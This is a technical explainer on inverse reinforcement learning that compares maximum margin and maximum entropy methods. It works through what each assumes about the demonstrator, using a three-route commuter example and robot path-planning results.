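# Maximum margin and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning: what each assumes about the demonstrator

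## Why must a learner assume something about the demonstrator?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical score for what an agent is trying to achieve, from the agent's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised the inverse problem mathematically in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that covers the field alongside a parallel literature in economics, Ng and Russell wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to supply a reward from which an artificial agent could learn to act well in a particular domain.

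The second use addresses the difficulty of choosing reward weights by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians, lane changes and more. Abbeel and Ng admit that they could not confidently write down the weights, although both can drive. Demonstrating is much easier, but copying the demonstrated actions doesn't tell a learner what to do in situations the demonstrations don't cover. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a robot that learns to cross a city from example routes. The robot can't use a copied right turn at a junction the demonstrator never reached, but it can apply a preference for fast roads with few stop signs anywhere in the city.

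So there are good reasons to want the reward itself. The difficulty is that behaviour alone does not determine it.

### Basic terms, and a driver with three routes

IRL usually takes place in a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential decisions made up of states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward. For a driver, a state might be a junction and an action a turn. The transition probabilities give the chance of ending up in each state after taking a given action in a given state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. A policy, written π, is a rule giving the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory τ, which is one sequence of states and actions. In the basic problem the learner knows the whole MDP except the reward, and sees either the demonstrator's full policy or, more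 realistically, a few trajectories. (The literature often calls the demonstrator "the expert", a word that already assumes a good deal.)

Many methods also assume that the reward is linear in features. A feature is a measurable property of behaviour, such as time spent or collisions suffered. Write f(τ) for the list of feature totals along a trajectory and w for the reward weights, one number per feature. The reward of the trajectory is then

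w · f(τ) = w₁f₁(τ) + w₂f₂(τ) + …

The learner knows the features and looks for w. A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are the average of f(τ) over the trajectories the policy produces. Because the reward is linear in the features, the policy's expected reward is w · μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same reward on average, even if they drive differently.

The running example is a driver with three routes to work. Each route has two features, its travel time in tens of minutes and its number of difficult turns. Both features have a minus sign, so a positive weight means the driver dislikes that quantity.

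| Route | Minutes | Difficult turns | Features f | Trips out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 30 | 0 | (−3, 0) | 6 |
| Main road | 20 | 2 | (−2, −2) | 3 |
| Back streets | 20 | 4 | (−2, −4) | 1 |

Write f̄ for the demonstrator's mean features. Here

f̄ = 0.6 × (−3, 0) + 0.3 × (−2, −2) + 0.1 × (−2, −4) = (−2.6, −1.0),

or 26 minutes and one difficult turn on an average trip.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

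Even if the demonstrator is perfectly optimal and the learner knows the policy exactly, the reward is still undetermined. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, since every policy then earns the same. An algorithm that only has to find a reward under which the observed policy is optimal can therefore return zero.

Ng and Russell characterised the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. In the simplest version the reward depends only on the state, and R is the list of rewards, one per state. Relabel the actions so that the observed policy takes action 1 in every state. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under action 1, Pₐ the table under some other action a, and I the identity matrix. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture from Seoul National University, derives the condition from the definition of optimality in a few steps:

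1. The long-run value V of following the policy satisfies V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R.
2. The policy is optimal exactly when no single change of action leads, on average, to states of higher value. That means P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state and for every alternative a.
3. Substituting the first line into the second gives (P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every alternative a.

Because the transition probabilities and the policy are known, the conditions for the policy to be optimal are linear inequalities on R, one for each state and each alternative action. In an example with two states, action 1 always leads to the second state and action 2 always leads to the first. If the demonstrator always chooses action 1, the inequalities reduce to R₂ ≥ R₁. An observer who knows this policy perfectly learns that the second state's reward is at least as high as the first's, but not how much higher it is.

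The same ambiguity exists in general. If R satisfies the inequalities, so does any positive multiple of R, and so does the sum of any two solutions. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for rewards that depend on both state and action, and point out that infinitely many rewards satisfy it, including constant ones. Real data constrain the reward even less. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the input is usually a small set of trajectories that covers only some of the states, so the learner does not see the whole policy.

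Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward changes no decision. Other differences between rewards affect decisions only when circumstances change. For example, a second driver takes the motorway on every trip, which is optimal whenever w₁ ≤ 2w₂ and w₁ ≤ 4w₂. The weights (1, 1) and (1.8, 1) both satisfy these conditions. Then a tunnel opens that takes ten minutes and has three difficult turns, so its features are (−1, −3). Under (1, 1) the motorway scores −3 and the tunnel −4, so the driver should stay on the motorway. Under (1.8, 1) the motorway scores −5.4 and the tunnel −4.8, so the driver should switch. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, treat this as the central obstacle to carrying learned behaviour into a new environment, because rewards that fit the old behaviour can have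 different optimal policies in the new one.

### Equal performance without the true reward

There is a way around part of the problem. Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can do as well as the demonstrator without finding out what the reward is. Suppose the learner finds a policy π whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, and take f̄ for the moment as exact. The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so for every w of length at most 1,

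|w · μ(π) − w · f̄| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − f̄‖ ≤ ε.

The bound holds for all such weights, including the true ones. In the route example, any habit that averages 26 minutes and one difficult turn earns −2.6w₁ − 1.0w₂, the same reward as the driver, no matter how much or how little the driver dislikes difficult turns.

The guarantee holds even if the demonstrator is not optimal, but a learner that matches a mediocre driver will be equally mediocre. In practice the learner must estimate f̄ from a sample of trajectories. Abbeel and Ng prove that a sufficient sample size grows a little faster than the number of features and with the inverse square of ε, but does not depend on the number of states. If the true reward is only roughly linear in the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in the linear approximation.

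But matching the demonstrator's feature expectations does not determine the policy. A learner can flip a coin at the start of each trip and follow one policy on heads and another on tails. The feature expectations of this mixture are the weighted average of those of the two policies, so they can match the demonstrator's even if the demonstrator would never follow either policy.

The three-route example is too small to show this, because its feature vectors form a triangle and only the 6–3–1 split gives (−2.6, −1.0). If we add a coast road that takes 30 minutes and has two difficult turns, with features (−3, −2), the split is no longer unique. Five trips by motorway, four by main road and one by the coast road give the same mean, as does any blend of this split with the original one. In realistic problems, matching leaves much more of the policy undetermined. One of Abbeel and Ng's test grids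 has 16,384 cells, four actions and 64 features. Matching fixes at most 64 numbers, while a policy on that grid has 49,152 free probabilities.

Matching also doesn't determine what to do about the tunnel. The guarantee holds in the environment where the demonstrations took place, and Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. To predict behavior in new conditions, or to find out what somebody wants, the learner has to choose a particular w.

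### Two choices that every method makes

If the first driver is perfectly optimal, the three routes in the ten mixed trips must all have the same reward. The main road and the back streets take equally long and differ only in their turns, so they can tie only if turns have zero weight. The motorway is ten minutes slower, so it can then tie with the other two only if time has zero weight too. The only linear reward under which all ten trips are optimal is therefore w = 0, which gives every possible route the same reward and so provides no information about the driver's preferences.

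Something has to give. Perhaps the trip through the back streets was a slip. Perhaps the driver had a parcel to drop off, a motive that the two features leave out. The ten trips cannot settle which, so the learner must bring an assumption about how this driver turns preferences into choices. That assumption is the behavioural model. Lazzati and Metelli list the common ones:

- the demonstrator follows an optimal policy;
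- the demonstrator follows the policy that is best once randomness itself earns a bonus;
- the demonstrator picks each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's long-run value.

An IRL algorithm works backwards through this link from behaviour to reward. With no link, there is nothing to work backwards through.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone does not determine the reward behind it. They call any function from rewards to policies a planner, and allow planners of every degree of rationality. For every policy and every reward, some planner then turns that reward into that policy, because one planner ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. The driver's record would fit a person who dislikes difficult turns and mostly avoids them, but it would fit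 equally well a person who loves difficult turns and is very bad at finding them.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the second story. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length of the shortest program that describes the pair, and some absurd pairs, such as a zero reward with a planner that ignores it, are simpler than any sensible account of a human being. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language and the result holds only for a "reasonable" one. The one-line theorem does not need this condition, and it is enough to show that an assumption about the demonstrator has to come from outside the data. Watching the demonstrator in more environments does not necessarily remove the need for one.

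Fixing a behavioural model removes much of this freedom, though how much depends on the model. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues against citing constant rewards as proof that IRL is hopeless. A constant reward explains any behaviour if the demonstrator is optimal, because every action is then equally good. But if the demonstrator chooses noisily, with better options more likely, a constant reward predicts that the driver will use the three routes equally often, and the 6–3–1 record is evidence against that. A noisy demonstrator can in this respect reveal more than an optimal one, because how often it makes each worse choice helps show how much worse that choice is.

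Even so, a family of rewards usually survives. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the result for one standard noisy model. Choose any function Φ of the state, and replace the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(next state)] − Φ(s),

where E is the average over possible next states. The choice probabilities stay exactly the same: whatever bonus the new reward pays for arriving in a state, it takes back on departure. For an unrestricted reward function, behaviour in a single environment cannot detect Φ. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that the same demonstrator, observed under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments, can give enough information to remove this freedom up to a constant. Restricting the reward to a few features can also shrink the family, at the price of assuming that those features are the right ones.

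When several rewards remain possible, the learner needs a rule for picking among them, separate from its behavioural model. Choi and Kim show that many IRL algorithms optimise an objective with two parts, one measuring how well a reward fits the behaviour and the other expressing a preference among rewards. Lazzati and Metelli sort the existing rules by how they handle the remaining uncertainty. Some methods accept any reward that fits, without ensuring that it is the true one. Others protect against the worst case among the rewards that fit, or average over all those rewards.

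Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the two choices separately because they go wrong in different ways. If the behavioural model is correct, the true reward is among the candidates, and one can work out how widely the candidates differ. If the model is wrong, which is called misspecification, the true reward may not be among them, and more demonstrations of the same kind will not fix this. How much either failure matters depends on the learner's purpose. Skalse and Abate observe that a false reward is acceptable for a learner that only has to imitate, provided it produces good behaviour, but not for one that has to find out what a person wants.

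The maximum margin method assumes the demonstrator is optimal or nearly so, and picks the reward under which the demonstration outscores the alternatives by the largest margin. The maximum entropy method instead picks the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable, assuming the demonstrator chooses noisily.

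## How does the maximum margin method work, and what does it assume?

The maximum margin method rules out the zero reward by looking for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour scores clearly higher than the alternatives. Between 2000 and 2006, researchers widened the set of alternatives from the other actions available in each state to a growing list of policies, and finally to every other path across a map.

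### The gap to the second-best action

To choose among the rewards that satisfy their inequalities, Ng and Russell looked at how much the demonstrator would lose by deviating. In each state s, the learner compares the long-run value that the observed action leads to, on average, with the value that the best other action leads to. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate the rule in full. Among the rewards that satisfy the inequalities and never exceed some size Rmax in any state, choose the one that maximises

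Σₛ [ (P₁V)(s) − max over a ≠ 1 of (PₐV)(s) ] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|.

The first sum is the total gap. It needs the limit Rmax because doubling the rewards doubles the gap. The second sum penalises non-zero rewards so that only a few states have any reward, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

In the earlier two-state example, the gap is R₂ − R₁ in both states, so the learner maximises 2(R₂ − R₁) − λ(|R₁| + |R₂|). The answer is R₂ = Rmax and R₁ = −Rmax if λ is below 2, and zero in both states if λ is above 2. The behaviour established only that R₂ is at least as large as R₁. The rest of the answer comes from the rule and from the user's choice of λ and Rmax. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* presents the rule as a heuristic.

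The maximum margin method can be a good heuristic. Zhu and colleagues gave it the complete optimal policy for a 16 × 16 grid in which moves sometimes went in the wrong direction. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 means identical except for scale and a random reward scores about 0. The best policy under the recovered reward agreed with the demonstrator's in 94% of states.

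But the inequalities must hold exactly, and real behaviour is often inconsistent. A demonstrator who pursues one subgoal after another may go left from a certain state and later go right from the same state. Zhu and colleagues warn that the method is then likely to return the zero reward. They suggest splitting the record wherever the subgoal changes and fitting a separate reward to each piece.

### Abbeel and Ng's margin step

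Abbeel and Ng moved the comparison from single actions to whole policies. Their algorithm, which produces the feature matching described in the previous section, keeps a list of policies and repeats four steps:

1. Start the list with any policy.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the largest margin t. In symbols, maximise t subject to w · f̄ ≥ w · μ(πⱼ) + t for every policy πⱼ on the list.
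3. If t is below a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for these weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the calculation a support vector machine uses to separate two groups of points with the widest possible gap. Here one group contains only the demonstrator's feature expectations, and the other contains those of the policies on the list.

The driver with three routes has mean features of (−2.6, −1.0). If the list starts with the main road, the algorithm runs on this example as follows.

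| Round | Routes on the list | Margin t | Weights w | Best route under w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main road | 1.17 | (−0.51, 0.86) | Motorway |
| 2 | Main road, motorway | 0.09 | (−0.89, −0.45) | Back streets |
| 3 | All three | 0 | none needed | none needed |

A positive weight means dislike, so the driver seems to avoid difficult turns in the first round and enjoy them in the second. Each set of weights defines a reward under which the driver still does better than every route on the list, but it isn't an estimate of what the driver wants. The algorithm stops when no reward gives the driver a clear advantage over the list. It outputs a mixture of the three routes in the proportions 6–3–1.

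Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They also suggest that, instead of using the mixture, a person could inspect the policies and pick an acceptable one. With k features, the person would have to inspect at most k + 1 policies. Either way, the learner gets a policy but no single reward that it could use on a new map.

### Maximum margin planning

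In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) needed a single reward that outdoor robots could use on new maps. The software of such a robot typically has a perception part, which turns sensor readings into features such as slope and vegetation, and a planning part, which finds the path with the lowest total cost across a map. (A cost is a negative reward.) Engineers usually tuned the conversion from features to costs by hand, watching the robot and adjusting. Maximum margin planning (MMP) learns this conversion from example paths, which can come from several maps with different starting points and goals.

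Let τᵢ be the i-th of N demonstrated paths. For any other path τ between the same endpoints, the path loss Lᵢ(τ) measures how far τ departs from τᵢ, and it is zero for τᵢ itself. A simple choice is to count the places on τ that the demonstrator did not visit. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results from a smoothed count, which charges little for a path that runs close beside the demonstrated one. MMP asks for weights such that, for every τ,

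w · f(τᵢ) ≥ w · f(τ) + Lᵢ(τ).

A near copy of the demonstration may score almost as well as the original, while a path on the far side of the map must score much worse.

These constraints need two additions. If the demonstration beats every other path by any amount at all, multiplying w by a large enough number produces whatever margin one likes, so MMP looks for the smallest weights that do the job. Fixing the margin and shrinking the weights has the same effect as fixing the length of the weights and widening the margin, which is what Abbeel and Ng did. And because there may be no weights that meet every constraint, each demonstration gets a slack variable ζᵢ, the amount by which it may fall short, at a price:

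minimise (1/N) Σᵢ ζᵢ + (λ/2)‖w‖²

subject to w · f(τᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ w · f(τ) + Lᵢ(τ) for every i and every τ.

The number λ, the strength of regularisation, sets how much the learner values small weights over small shortfalls.

There are too many constraints to check one by one, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the map. A robot that crosses a grid of 20 blocks by 20, moving only north and east, has about 138 billion paths to choose from. But if the constraint for demonstration i holds for the path with the largest right-hand side, it holds for all the others. Finding that path is an ordinary planning problem, provided that the path loss, like the reward, is a sum over the steps of the path. In this method, called loss-augmented planning, the learner adds each step's loss to that step's reward and gives the altered map to a standard planner. This makes wrong turns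 look better during training than they are, so the demonstration has to beat the other paths by a margin.

At the solution each slack is exactly as large as it has to be. Substituting that amount for ζᵢ removes the constraints and leaves one function to minimise:

(1/N) Σᵢ [ max over τ of ( w · f(τ) + Lᵢ(τ) ) − w · f(τᵢ) ] + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The expression in square brackets is the hinge loss. It is zero when the demonstration beats every alternative by the required margin, and otherwise rises in proportion to the shortfall. The whole function is convex, so it has no false minima in which a search could get stuck.

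The hinge loss also limits how much the learner's plan can differ from the demonstration. Let τ̂ be the path that the planner picks under w after training, without the handicap. It scores at least as well as the demonstration, so w · f(τ̂) − w · f(τᵢ) is at least zero. The bracket is at least this difference plus Lᵢ(τ̂), so it is at least Lᵢ(τ̂), the path loss of the learner's plan. If training makes the hinge loss small, the plan must therefore be close to the demonstration, whatever the demonstrator was trying to do.

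To minimise the function, Ratliff and colleagues use the subgradient method, a version of gradient descent for functions with corners. Write τᵢ* for the loss-augmented plan. The slope of the bracket is then f(τᵢ*) − f(τᵢ), the planned feature counts minus the demonstrated ones, and each update with step size α is

w ← w − α [ (1/N) Σᵢ ( f(τᵢ*) − f(τᵢ) ) + λw ].

For example, suppose the demonstration is the motorway, any other route has a path loss of 1, and w starts at zero. All three routes score 0, and the handicap raises the main road and the back streets to 1. If the planner breaks the tie in favour of the main road, the main road's features minus the motorway's are (−2, −2) − (−3, 0) = (1, −2). Subtracting 0.2 times this difference from w gives w = (−0.2, 0.4). The motorway now scores 0.6, the main road −0.4 and the back streets −1.2. The motorway leads by the required 1, so the only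 update left is the slight pull of λw towards zero.

Each update runs the planner once per demonstration, so MMP can use any fast existing planner, such as A* search, which is common in robotics. With a small constant step size, the weights quickly get close to the minimum. Shrinking the steps over time lets them reach the minimum itself, but more slowly.

Ratliff and colleagues also prove a regret bound, a limit on the total error of a learner that meets one planning problem after another and sees the right path after each attempt. Suppose some weights w* meet every margin, and the features at each step have length at most 1. Then the total path loss over n problems is at most

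‖w*‖ √( n (1 + ln n) ).

The average per problem is thus at most about 0.24‖w*‖ after 100 problems and 0.03‖w*‖ after 10,000, regardless of the size of the map. *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, a follow-up by Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, drops the condition that some w* meets every margin. This adds the total hinge loss of w* to the bound, so the guaranteed average error no longer shrinks to zero if the demonstrations are inconsistent.

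The first experiments were small and mostly used images. MMP was trained on one path drawn on a satellite image, with features that recorded little more than colour, and learned to follow roads in a part of the image not used for training. When trained on a different path on the same image, it learned to stay among the trees. Ratliff and colleagues also used laser data from a helicopter to compare MMP with a classifier that predicted the next move from local features. The classifier got 70 to 85% of moves right but still produced poor paths because it didn't plan ahead. A cost map labelled by hand did better than the classifier but clearly worse than MMP, even though the trainer who labelled it had already seen MMP's cost maps.

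### What MMP concludes about the three routes

The path loss is still 1 for any route other than the demonstrated one. For the driver who uses the motorway on all ten trips, the smallest weights that meet the margins are (−0.2, 0.4), the same weights that the single update found. Under these weights, the driver dislikes difficult turns, which is reasonable, and mildly likes spending time on the road, which is not. Nothing in the setup requires time to count against a route. The motorway is slower and has fewer turns, so liking long journeys and disliking turns both help to explain the choice, and using both features keeps the weights small.

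For the driver with the 6–3–1 record, very light regularisation (any λ up to 0.1) gives the weights (−1, 0). The motorway scores 3, and the other two routes tie at 2. The hinge loss is zero on the six motorway trips. On the other four it is 2, because the chosen route trails by 1 when it should have led by 1. The average is 0.8, and no other weights do better. Any larger lead for the motorway would increase the loss on those four trips. A lead of exactly 1 over both alternatives requires the main road and the back streets to tie, which again forces the weight on turns to zero. Only time is left to explain the driver's choices, so the weights imply that the driver prefers longer journeys.

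Under either fit, the driver should turn down a new ten-minute road with no difficult turns and stay on the thirty-minute motorway.

Using outside knowledge to restrict the weights would help. Ratliff and colleagues allow this, and planners such as A* need positive costs anyway. If neither weight may be negative, the fit becomes (0, 0.5), which implies no perverse preferences but is the same for both drivers. These weights alone therefore cannot distinguish the driver who never leaves the motorway from the one who leaves it on four trips out of ten.

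The answer also depends on the units. If the table gave travel time in minutes instead of tens of minutes, the fit for the driver who always takes the motorway would change from (−0.2, 0.4) to about (−0.96, 0.02), converted back to the original units. The first fit describes a driver who mostly avoids turns, and the second describes one who mostly enjoys long drives, though the behaviour is the same. This happens because MMP prefers small weights, and a feature whose range is ten times larger can produce the same differences in cost with a much smaller weight. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell acknowledge this in *Learning to Search*, a later extension of MMP.

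### Does MMP assume an optimal demonstrator?

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that MMP has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and much better than any alternative. They expect this to happen often, either because the demonstrator is imperfect or because the planner's model leaves out something that mattered to the demonstrator, such as the parcel that may have sent our driver through the back streets. One of these critics, J. Andrew Bagnell, is also an author of the MMP paper.

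Ratliff and colleagues, who developed MMP, argue that it assumes less about the demonstrator than matching feature expectations does, which they say makes sense for a learner who believes that the demonstrator is acting near-optimally in the MDP. MMP aims only to reproduce the demonstrator's output and is "agnostic about a real underlying MDP or reward function". It uses rewards and planning as a convenient way to generate sensible paths, and the learner need not believe that the demonstrator thinks in a similar way.

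The mathematics partly supports the agnostic reading. The proof that the hinge loss bounds the path loss makes no assumption about how the demonstrator chose. For the 6–3–1 driver, MMP always predicts the motorway and is wrong on four trips out of ten, which is the best that any learner predicting a single route can do on this record. Judged only as imitation, the fit with the absurd preference for long journeys is therefore as good as any such learner can achieve.

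However, the guarantee is strong only when the hinge loss is small, so the critics' condition still matters. The 6–3–1 driver's average hinge loss is 0.8 while the actual average error is 0.4, so the bound is already loose. The problem is worse for a less regular driver, whose ten trips might split 4–3–3. A lead of 1 for the motorway would then give a loss of 0 on four trips and 2 on the other six, for an average of 1.2. Zero weights give a loss of 1 on every trip, and no other weights give a lower average. MMP then finds no preference, although the motorway is still the most popular route and the best guess. With equal path losses, MMP gives a route a lead only if it accounts for more than half of the trips.

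Agnosticism is also a drawback for anyone who wants to know the reward. If MMP does not assume that the demonstrator was maximising anything, its weights are settings for a planner, and there is no reason to read them as preferences. A user who does read them that way has to assume that the demonstrator was trying to take the best path and nearly always succeeded, which MMP's developers declined to assume.

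### Demonstrations that no reward can explain

People rarely draw the best path, even when they are trying to. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell encountered this problem while extending MMP to cost functions that are not linear in the features. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues, 2006) had taken the first step by letting the learner construct new features during training. The later method, LEARCH (short for "learning to search"), is simpler. In each round it plans a loss-augmented path, labels the places along that path +1 and the places along the demonstrated path −1, and trains a standard regression model to predict the labels from the features. It then adds a small multiple of the prediction to the logarithm of the cost. This raises costs where the planner went wrong and lowers them where the demonstrator went. Costs always stay positive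 because the method adjusts their logarithm.

Suppose a demonstrator crossing a meadow keeps well clear of an obstacle in the middle and crosses 14 squares of grass where 10 would do. All the grass has the same features, so every square has the same cost c. The demonstrated path costs 14c and the short path 10c, so the short path costs less for every positive c. Ratliff and colleagues call such a demonstration unachievable. It would be optimal only if c were zero, and the updates push c toward zero. In each round, 14 labels push the cost of grass down and 10 push it up, so the cost keeps falling.

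This also makes other demonstrations harder to fit. A second path that keeps off the grass can be optimal only when the penalty for crossing grass is high, but fitting the first path keeps lowering that penalty. Ratliff and colleagues report that a high percentage of paths drawn by people are slightly unachievable, often only a few per cent too long.

Ratliff and colleagues first fix this by dividing each path's feature counts by their overall size before comparing them, so that 14 squares of grass and 10 squares of grass both become 1 and cancel out. Where the two paths cross different terrain, the learner can still use the comparison to decide which costs to raise and which to lower. They prove that, unless the two sets of counts are exactly proportional, the normalised update still has a component in the direction of the original one. In their tests, normalising reduced the path loss on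 demonstrations held back from training.

Another kind of error is a demonstrated path that passes too close to an obstacle, from which the learner would wrongly infer that crossing the obstacle has a low cost. The fix is to treat the demonstration as roughly right and draw a corridor around it. Instead of requiring the demonstrated path to have the lowest cost, the learner then requires only that some path inside the corridor does.

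With a corridor, MMP's objective is no longer guaranteed to be convex. In the original problem the demonstrated path is fixed, so its cost is a linear function of the weights, and subtracting the minimum over all paths leaves a convex function. With a corridor, the first term is also a minimum over many paths, and the difference between two minima need not be convex. The search can then end at a poor solution, depending on where it starts. Ratliff and colleagues acknowledge that this can be made to happen with a single path, but with more than a few demonstrations they found all the solutions they reached quite satisfactory. A moderate corridor improved results on held-back paths, but one that was too wide made them worse.

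They used both repairs on Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road robot that plans long routes from aerial and satellite data. A colleague who had not worked on the cost maps drew test paths across an area of about 60 square kilometres. The average path loss was 0.551 with the learned cost map and 0.675 with one engineers had tuned by hand. In two field comparisons, Crusher drove slightly farther with the learned maps but crossed easier ground, so its total cost was 23% lower in one and 15% lower in the other. Those cost figures came from the robot's own sensors, so they measure how well the routes suited Crusher, not how closely the learned costs matched anybody's preferences.

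The driver with the 6–3–1 record differs from a demonstrator who draws a good path with an unsteady hand. The back streets are a separate route, not an imprecise attempt to follow the motorway. A corridor wide enough to include both would also include the main road, so the learner would have no choice of route left to explain.

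## How does the maximum entropy method work, and what does it assume?

The maximum entropy method (MaxEnt) assigns a probability to every possible trajectory and finds the reward weights that make the observed trips as probable as possible. It therefore uses how often the demonstrator took each route. By contrast, the driver with the 6–3–1 record took the main road three times as often as the back streets, and lightly regularised MMP would return the same weights if the counts for those two routes were swapped. Ziebart and colleagues developed MaxEnt to model the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose recorded trips were noisy and imperfect. The derivation below is for deterministic worlds, where each action has one certain outcome.

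### From matched features to an exponential distribution

Ziebart and colleagues start from Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the demonstrator's average features, but they apply it to a probability distribution P over whole trajectories:

Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̄.

Usually many distributions satisfy this, as the 6–3–1–0 and 5–4–0–1 splits do on the map with the coast road. To choose among them, Ziebart and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy, which Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. The entropy of a distribution,

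H(P) = −Σ P(τ) log P(τ),

measures how uncertain it is. It is zero when one trajectory is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The principle tells the learner to take the matching distribution with the highest entropy, because any other would favour some trajectories for reasons the features do not supply. The two splits have entropies of 0.90 and 0.94. The maximum, 1.00, gives the motorway 54% of trips, the main road 36%, the back streets 4% and the coast road 6%.

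*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) mentions a second argument for the principle. Suppose a forecaster is penalized by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome, and an opponent tries to maximize the expected penalty by choosing the true distribution from all those that match the demonstrator's average feature values. The maximum entropy forecast then has the smallest expected penalty.

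The form of the answer follows from a standard calculation with Lagrange multipliers:

1. Give each constraint a multiplier. Use a list w, with one number per feature, for the match, and a single number ν for the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. The function to maximise is then −Σ P(τ) log P(τ) + w · (Σ P(τ) f(τ) − f̄) + ν (Σ P(τ) − 1).
2. Differentiate with respect to the probability of one trajectory and set the result to zero: −log P(τ) − 1 + w · f(τ) + ν = 0.
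3. Solve for the probability: P(τ) = exp(ν − 1) × exp(w · f(τ)).
4. The first factor is the same for every trajectory, so its only job is to make the probabilities sum to 1.

The result is

P(τ) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w · f(τ′)) over all possible trajectories τ′.

The sum Z is the partition function. With three routes it has three terms, but on a real map it can have billions, which is the method's main computational difficulty. The multipliers w appear exactly where reward weights would, so w · f(τ) acts as the reward of the trajectory, even though the original problem did not include a reward. Gleave and Toyer say only that interpreting the multipliers this way is "(somewhat) justified", because computing the resulting behaviour closely resembles ordinary planning.

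### Fitting the weights is maximum likelihood

The derivation gives the form of the distribution but not the values of w. Substituting the exponential form back into the function in step 1 leaves

log Z(w) − w · f̄.

For any w, this is at least as large as the highest entropy a matching distribution can reach, because matching distributions have no mismatch penalty. The right multipliers minimize this upper bound.

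A statistician could arrive at the same place without mentioning entropy, by assuming that trajectories follow the exponential distribution and choosing the w that makes the N demonstrations most probable. Their average log-probability is

(1/N) Σᵢ log P(τᵢ) = w · f̄ − log Z(w),

which is the expression above with its sign reversed. Maximising one minimises the other. The likelihood version also works for rewards that are not linear in features, such as the output of a neural network, but Gleave and Toyer point out that the feature-matching justification then no longer applies.

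To find the maximum, the learner needs the slope. The derivative of log Z(w) is Σ P(τ) f(τ), the features that the model expects, so the gradient of the average log-likelihood is

f̄ − Σ P(τ) f(τ),

the demonstrated features minus the expected ones. If the demonstrator's trips contain fewer difficult turns than the model expects, the weight against turns goes up. When the gradient reaches zero, the features match.

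The search can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global, because the function it minimizes, log Z(w) − w · f̄, is convex. The second derivative of log Z(w) in any direction is the variance, across trajectories, of the corresponding combination of features, and a variance is never negative. That makes log Z(w) convex, and subtracting a linear term doesn't change this. Ziebart and colleagues claim convexity only for deterministic worlds.

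### Fitting the three routes by hand

On the original map, without the coast road, two ratios are enough to find the weights. The main road and the back streets differ by two turns, and the driver took the former three times as often:

2w₂ = log 3, so w₂ = 0.549.

The motorway has two fewer turns than the main road but takes ten minutes longer, and the driver took it twice as often:

2w₂ − w₁ = log 2, so w₁ = 0.405.

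With these weights, the exponentiated rewards of the three routes are 0.296, 0.148 and 0.049. Dividing each by their sum, Z = 0.494, gives probabilities of exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The driver dislikes both travel time and difficult turns, and one such turn is as bad as about 13.5 minutes of travel.

Gradient ascent finds the same weights less directly. At w = 0 each route has a probability of one third, so the model's expected features are (−2.33, −2). The demonstrated mean is (−2.6, −1.0), which gives a gradient of (−0.27, 1.0). The first step therefore makes the driver seem to like long journeys, because the real driver spends more time on the road than a random one would. As the weight on turns grows, it explains more of the motorway's popularity. Once the motorway's probability under the model exceeds 0.6, the weight on time starts to rise.

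The table compares the results with those of MMP for three drivers from the previous section.

| Motorway, main road, back streets | MMP weights | MaxEnt weights | MaxEnt probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–3–1 | (−1, 0) | (0.405, 0.549) | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| 4–3–3 | (0, 0) | (−0.288, 0) | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| 10–0–0 | (−0.2, 0.4) | no finite answer | approach 1, 0, 0 |

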